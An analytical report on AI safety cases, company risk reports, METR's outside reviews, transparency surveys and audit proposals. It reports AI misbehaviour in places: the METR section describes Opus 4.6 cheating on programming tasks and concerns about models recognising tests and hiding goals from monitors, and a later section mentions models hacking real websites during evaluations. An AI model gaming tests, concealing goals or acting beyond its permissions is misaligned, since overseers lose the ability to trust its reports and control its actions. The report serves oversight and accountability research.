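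For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the report's full text, including passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with an internal review and sample test data. It also spoke to staff and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. In one answer, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable, which makes the model harder to monitor by reading that reasoning.

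METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. It agreed with the first general claim and mostly with the other two. Its main criticism was that Anthropic had applied the claim about hidden reasoning too broadly. The claim covered complex tasks, but recognising a test may be simple enough for a model to do without writing anything down. If so, Anthropic's tests of the model's goals were less reassuring than the company suggested. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic made changes, the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

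The second report, on Claude Opus 4.6, reached a similar conclusion. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had seen the full text, a draft internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. But it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR had caught the model cheating in more than 10 percent of runs on one set of long programming tasks. This made METR less sure that Anthropic had found all the serious misbehaviour, though it doesn't prove that the model has hidden goals.

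METR also wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. After Anthropic revised the report on 3 March, METR removed two significant and six minor issues in a second version of its review but kept the same overall conclusion. It recommends that people read the first version, which assesses the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

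The third review, in May 2026, covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent research that the tests no longer gave a useful upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

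METR describes the survey's faults in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1 percent, so even 16 identical answers could not show that the risk was very low. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the company pressed them hard, but employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey to give answers that imply low risk. METR also pointed out that the survey question did not cover the danger that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it.

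There are two versions of this review as well. In the original, METR objected to Anthropic's report that no participant thought the model met the threshold, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's own March review had stated that all five changed their answers, so it took another round of questions to find the mistake. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements, so it dropped one significant and one minor issue but kept its verdict that the evidence was inadequate.

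In both versions, METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its reasons came largely from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. A reader could therefore accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting its argument. Anthropic would need a better argument for its next model, which would not yet have had months of public use at release.

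### The Nimrod inquiry

The people who write a safety case usually work for the organisation that wants to use the system, or for a contractor it pays. They know which conclusion their employer hopes for, and can easily collect evidence for it and stop once they have enough. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. The case can then look thorough because its writers have worked hard, but only to show that the system is safe.

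The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people who wrote it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the work to the original manufacturers, and that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base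 had no part in it. The safety case left 40 percent of the risks open or without proper protection, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. According to a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Haddon-Cave wrote that military safety cases tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", because they were written to show that an aircraft was safe instead of to find what might make it unsafe. The Nimrod case alone can't show how common this is, and the inquiry also found incompetence, poor maintenance of an ageing aircraft and budget cuts. But Haddon-Cave noted that an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases, which companies produced mainly to satisfy the regulations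 and often left to outside consultants.

The Nimrod is also a reason to be careful with METR's appeals to public use. Thirty years of safe flying did not show that leaking fuel would never reach the hot pipe. Months without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating research are better evidence that it can't, since customers would have had good reason to use such an ability and talk about it. Weeks without a major incident are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goals, because a model hiding its goals would also cause few visible incidents.

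### Recorded doubts, outside reviewers and expiry conditions

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended shorter ones that the military would write itself, with help from crews and maintenance staff. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that writers would start from the dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that industry authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, later considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name probably wouldn't have helped much if the same contractors had kept writing the documents in the same way.

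Authors can counter their own bias by recording every serious doubt and then answering it or explaining why they accept the risk. Recording a doubt helps readers find a weak point, but it doesn't strengthen the argument until someone deals with the doubt. DeepMind recorded doubts fairly well. It had already raised ten of the 20 that Barrett's team listed about its case, including that companies might oversee AI less closely than they oversee people. But DeepMind did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

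Outside reviewers have less reason to favour the company's conclusion. METR found a doubtful answer about training and a miscounted survey response, both of which Anthropic's own staff had missed. But all three of METR's reviews came out after Anthropic had released the models, too late to affect that decision. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the two 2026 reviews. It did not, but METR wants to limit the company's control to removing sensitive details. Outside reviews aren't automatic either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

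Expiry conditions deal with arguments that were sound when written but no longer are. Barrett's team wants developers to name the events that would require a new assessment, such as an update to the model, a jump in its test results or a new group of users. Anthropic similarly listed the claims that must stay true for its Opus 4.6 assessment to cover later models. METR asked Anthropic to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards. A condition like this is more useful than an expiry date alone, since the facts could change the week after publication.

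These measures only help if the people who approve a release understand the argument. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a safety case may no longer be evidence of that understanding. Writing a good case used to require a good understanding of the system, but now companies are in a hurry, and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has thought through. The researchers propose that decision makers show they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and name what they don't understand. They designed tests for this, using an imaginary robotics company as an example, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

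### The parts of the method that AI companies have left out

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the established method. Researchers often justify the approach by citing its long use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that record gives little support to a document that leaves out most of the method those industries used.

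Feakins and colleagues think the largest omission from AI safety cases is everything that happens before the finished model reaches the testers. In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify what could cause harm, record each hazard in a log, change the design to remove or reduce it, and document the risk that remains. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of the engineering decisions made throughout their development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Most AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue from its test results that it can be released.

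DeepMind's safety case fits this description. Barrett's team found three informal accounts of how harm might occur but no hazard log, no target for how far to reduce the risk and no figure for the risk that remained. DeepMind may have had such records and kept them private. Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that covers development, release and later use. When assessing the risk of biological and chemical weapons, for example, a developer would have to consider both which dangerous material to leave out of the training data and how often the finished model refuses requests.

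Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the older method's quantitative techniques may not transfer to AI, including mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, which are already difficult for much simpler programs. An engineer can usually explain what a valve is for and calculate when it will fail, but nobody can yet do the same for most of the numbers inside a language model. Hazard logs and records of design decisions don't require that kind of understanding, so developers could adopt them now. Even adopting the full method would not guarantee a sound case. The Nimrod safety case came from an industry with decades of experience of such records, and it still missed the fatal risk.

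## How far can outsiders rely on the documents companies publish?

METR found mistakes in Anthropic's safety arguments partly because it could read unpublished material and question the company's staff. Most readers have only the published documents. They can usually learn which tests a company chose to report and what it concluded from them, but they can rarely repeat a test or compare its result with anyone else's.

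### Surveys of model cards and test results

*AI Transparency Atlas* examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face and recorded whether each one covered 11 subjects in detail, only mentioned them, or left them out. More than 90 percent of the cards included the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65 percent included safety evaluation and about 60 percent included bias, though often superficially. The paper says several critical subjects appeared in fewer than half of the cards, but the only percentage it gives below half is for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, at about 20 percent.

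The same team had three language models score the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote, using a checklist that gives safety the most weight. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60 percent. The largest gap was deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of 200 possible points, compared with 124 of 200 for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety. These scores measure whether a company wrote about a subject, so a detailed report on a badly designed deception test could still earn full marks.

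Researchers led from Stanford University publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on how much they disclose. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for disclosing information about the model itself. No developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't rule out the kind of contamination that made SWE-bench Verified unreliable. xAI did well on the Atlas checklist despite its zero for model information in the index, which shows how much a transparency score depends on the items it covers.

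The largest survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 individual test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of the minimum settings needed to run the test again, such as the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders gave 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

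Some of these gaps may come from the collection process, since a leaderboard can omit a setting that the original report included. But it is also rare for anyone to check a result, and only 1.8 percent of the pairs had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues looked at 181 measurements that several organisations had reported, and the scores differed by more than their 5 percent threshold in 94 of them.

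Outsiders depend less on the developer's word for public safety benchmarks, where only 0.8 percent of results came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1 percent for tests of agents. But companies base many of their most serious judgements, such as whether a model could help someone make a new weapon, on private tests that outsiders can't run.

### Safety commitments that change without notice

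Most major developers also publish a safety framework, which states in advance what abilities would make a model too dangerous and what the company would do about them. Readers need to know when a framework changes, because a model that would have failed under the old version can pass under the new one.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of consecutive document versions from seven developers. For each material change to a commitment, Zhu checked whether someone reading only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it. Sometimes the company explained the change, and sometimes it mentioned only a general area, for example by writing that its requirements had become less prescriptive. The table shows six of the revisions.

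| Revision | Material changes | Explained | Partly explained | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | No account published | | |

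In the eight revisions where companies gave an account of what they had changed, they failed to mention 30 percent of the changes and only partly explained another 34 percent. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies left 70 percent of those changes unmentioned or only partly explained, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

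Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the earlier pace as an example. It removed that figure in a revision that it said "sharpened" its capability levels. In one version of its safety documentation, OpenAI committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version replaced this commitment with an optional clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's 12-item change log did not mention the change.

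Zhu did the coding with help from Claude models, and no second person checked it independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed with Zhu 94 percent of the time on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but only 76 percent when they also had to separate full explanations from partial ones, so the 30 percent figure is probably more reliable than the combined 64 percent. The study also can't show why companies left changes out, which may be because the people who write change logs are more interested in what they added.

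California's SB 53 requires large developers to justify a material change to their framework, but a company can do so in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. They could also publish a redline, a copy with all the edits marked, as Anthropic has done for five of its seven revisions. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully explained only three. Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, the one in the table.

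### Late, missing and very long documents

Companies have released some models before publishing their safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later. TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reports that Google had said it considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. This explanation is weak because people could already use the model, and calling it experimental did not make it less dangerous.

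In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and so would not get one (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). This reason has some merit, since a model that is weaker than its predecessors in every dangerous area probably adds little severe risk. But readers need at least a short set of test results to check that the model is weaker in those areas, and a less capable model can still give a patient bad advice.

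Anthropic usually dates its system cards to the day of release, but supporting documents can come later. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 was out by 6 February 2026, the date of the first entry in its change log, and Anthropic published the model's sabotage risk report on 10 February. A delay of a few days matters little to a researcher, but it means the first customers chose the model without the full argument for its safety.

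Companies also correct these documents after release. Anthropic dated its card for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28 May 2026 and corrected it on 3 June, because the company had reported a limit of a million tokens for one test when the model's token budget was unlimited. A public correction is better than a silent one, but anyone who had already compared that score with another model's needed to recheck the comparison.

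Anthropic's 5.1 system card has more than 200 pages and its August 2026 risk report has 186. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is short, partly because Google put its assessment of severe risks in a separate report.

Length also doesn't show how well a company has supported the claims that matter most. According to the table of contents of its August risk report, Anthropic spends about nine pages on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It spends less than a page on the claim that catastrophic harm would still be "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model had dangerous goals in most situations and nobody knew. Mowshowitz rejects the second claim, arguing that a company that has failed to detect such a problem is unlikely to have protected itself against it.

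Zhu's figures for framework revisions support a similar conclusion. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave a smaller share of their changes unexplained (a rank correlation of −0.58). The word count of a company's account was more weakly correlated with that share (−0.24). Both figures are rough because they come from only eight revisions.

### The author sells the product

The company that writes a system card also sells the model, so it loses money if it delays the release. It chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and decides which results to publish. It can mislead readers without writing anything false, for example by running fewer of the tests it expects the model to fail.

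A company that reports on its own model has a conflict of interest, but its document may still be accurate. The company also has good reasons to find faults, because its staff use the model every day and a serious accident would be expensive. Readers can't tell from the document which motive had more influence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares this self-assessment to students marking their own homework, and points out that outsiders usually can't see the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

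Employees sometimes know more than they can publish. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Few people could know more about how OpenAI produces its reports, so his resignation is a reason to read them more sceptically. But his criticism and OpenAI's reply are both too general to show which results to doubt, if any.

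### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published evidence against itself in its August 2026 risk report, which disclosed a serious failure of the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

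A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous conversations on platforms that about 50,000 contractors had access to. They produced around 133 million exchanges, and without the logs, nobody could find a dangerous conversation later except by going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic writes that many vendors could not have screened out even people at the lower of its two biological and chemical threat levels.

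Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

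This is decent evidence about the 62 conversations and weaker evidence about the red-teaming ones. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's conversations would have looked like ordinary work. Although no misuse was found in 30 random conversations, up to about 10 percent of the 378 could still have involved misuse. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous content. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

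Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, in February. It has now corrected the report and rates the risk from its models at that time as "low" instead of "very low". In the August report, it also raised its current misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section before publication, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and found the section largely faithful to what the company knew, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an especially informative incident, and it revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic printed these criticisms and called them fair. The review acknowledged that a Claude model assessing a report about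 Claude models is hardly an independent check, but it gave readers criticisms they could not have made from the public text.

All this makes the report harder to dismiss as advertising. Mowshowitz, who was sceptical when Anthropic began publishing risk reports, now believes the company reveals a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He found the August report moderately reassuring, provided Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst.

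Readers can't check whether a company is being honest, and even a completely honest company can disclose only the problems it has noticed. Anthropic did not notice all of its problems unaided. In April 2026, it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get into models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, which they could use without the biological filters for about two weeks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also discovered that its models had hacked real websites during evaluations only after trouble at OpenAI prompted it to check its records. Anthropic writes that, having found the filter failure, it thinks it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered.

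A company that is open about incidents can still change the standard it judges them by. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people make them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. A careful reader will see the change, which Anthropic announces near the front of the report, but someone who reads only that the models are below the threshold will miss it.

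### Reporting standards

Several proposals would let outsiders check more of what companies write, and the simplest are lists of what a report should contain. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting evaluations of dangerous abilities, beginning with chemistry and biology. A report that followed it would describe what each test measures, how the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model, and how well people do on the same task. Readers could then judge whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers did too little to draw it out.

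Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards to collect results now scattered across company reports, papers and leaderboards. In one example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, turns out to be its accuracy on one part of a 500-question version. A card can also show who reported a score, which settings are missing and whether anyone else got a different result. Each card has a plain-language view for officials and a detailed one for researchers.

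The cards give no grades, which removes one temptation to fill in boxes just to earn a score. But if a company never publishes a detail, such as how it prompted its model, the card can only show that the information is missing.

### Reproducibility rules

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require some of this for papers. They argue that the most important claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Their example is the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published evaluations. But parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and no third party could reproduce the main safety results.

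Under the proposed rule, researchers who claim that an advanced model is safe enough would have to list each such claim and the evidence for it. The evidence would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can see the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone, with enough detail to repeat the test | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong conclusion, with stated limits |
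| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only |

Suppose a company claims that its model can't help anyone design a new virus. Publishing the test questions and the model's best answers would be reckless. The company could instead show them to the confidential panel, and readers would learn that qualified people had examined the evidence. If the company refused to show the panel, it could still describe its work in the paper but could not use that work to conclude that the model was below a danger threshold.

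The last tier is the most useful part of the proposal because it penalizes secrecy. At present, a company can keep its evidence private and state its conclusion as confidently as if it had published it. But the rule would apply only to conference papers. A company could skip the conference and put the same claim in a system card, where most customers and journalists would look for it anyway.

### Outside audits

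An auditor can check things that no reporting standard would reveal. Anthropic's filters were on for the public but off for its contractors, so outsiders who tested the released models would have found nothing wrong. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have asked for a list of every way to access the models and checked the filters on each one.

Brundage and colleagues want audits that cover the whole company as well as its released models. Auditors would examine security, internal use of AI and how managers make decisions about safety. The researchers propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor uses more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines its risks more broadly. At the fourth, auditors could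 rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

The researchers recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and, soon, the second level for the leading companies. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and a separate body to check the auditors' work. These safeguards matter because an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a conflict of interest too. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they might gain from more demand for audits. That doesn't weaken their argument much, since people who do this work also know best what assessors are not allowed to see.

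METR's latest review shows how far current practice is from the second level. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. Readers can therefore trust that the review reflects METR's opinion. But reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument more easily than facts the company left out.

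Anthropic expects to give outside evaluators more access in future. It says that since April 2026 its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles severe risks, has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that a review is compulsory only when a model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and the company considers the report "significantly redacted". Both conditions leave much to Anthropic's judgement.

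An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It is the first American state law to require such audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly rely on companies to describe their own work truthfully.

The federal government has set an earlier deadline to carry out a voluntary White House accord from September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start before they know what to measure the companies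 against. The public will also learn little from the audits if the findings stay private.

### A show of safety

All of these remedies could produce more documents without making anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". The Nimrod safety case cost more than £400,000 and still missed the risk of the fire that killed the crew. A company under pressure to release a model could easily spend as much on documents that nobody uses to make a decision.

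Organisations sometimes maintain an impressive set of rules for outsiders while working differently in practice. Zhu found signs of this in the safety frameworks. One would expect such an organisation to advertise the rules it adds and keep quiet about those it loosens, and the AI companies did roughly that. The pattern has innocent explanations too, and Zhu draws no conclusion about intent.

A reader can look for signs that the process behind a document had some effect. Anthropic's corrected February rating is one, since a company that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to reopen a favourable verdict. Other signs would be a release delayed because of a test, or a safeguard added after an outsider's complaint. A long report in which every result favours release on the planned date is less convincing, even if each result is true.

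### Penalties for candour

Companies that admit problems attract more criticism than companies that say nothing. After Anthropic disclosed the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, led a demand for more information. In a follow-up letter, his office listed questions that it said Anthropic had "failed to fully answer". These included whether the company could now confirm that the three incidents it had found in 141,006 test runs were the only ones, and how close a model had come to obtaining funds.

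These are good questions, but a company that had never reviewed its test runs, or had kept the results to itself, would not have been asked them. OpenAI has had a similar experience. Newton (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail about the attack on Hugging Face. California's lawsuit over the attack now cites some of OpenAI's later disclosures as evidence against the company.

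A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise the next company to publish less. Its documents would contain only general statements that are hard to prove false, and a customer comparing the two companies might think it safer than Anthropic. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. The rivals may have had fewer failures, not looked for them, or found them and not disclosed them.

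It makes sense to punish companies more heavily for concealing a failure than for the failure itself, and to protect prompt corrections made in good faith, as SB 53 does for some statements. Excusing companies from the consequences of whatever they admit would go too far, because a company could then escape responsibility for serious negligence by disclosing it. Audits would help, since a company is more likely to report a problem if it expects an auditor to find it.

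Regulators could also ask every company the same specific questions. If all large developers had to report how much of their traffic ran without biological filters and for how long, outsiders could compare Anthropic's 133 million exchanges with its competitors' figures, and a company that left the answer blank would have to explain why.
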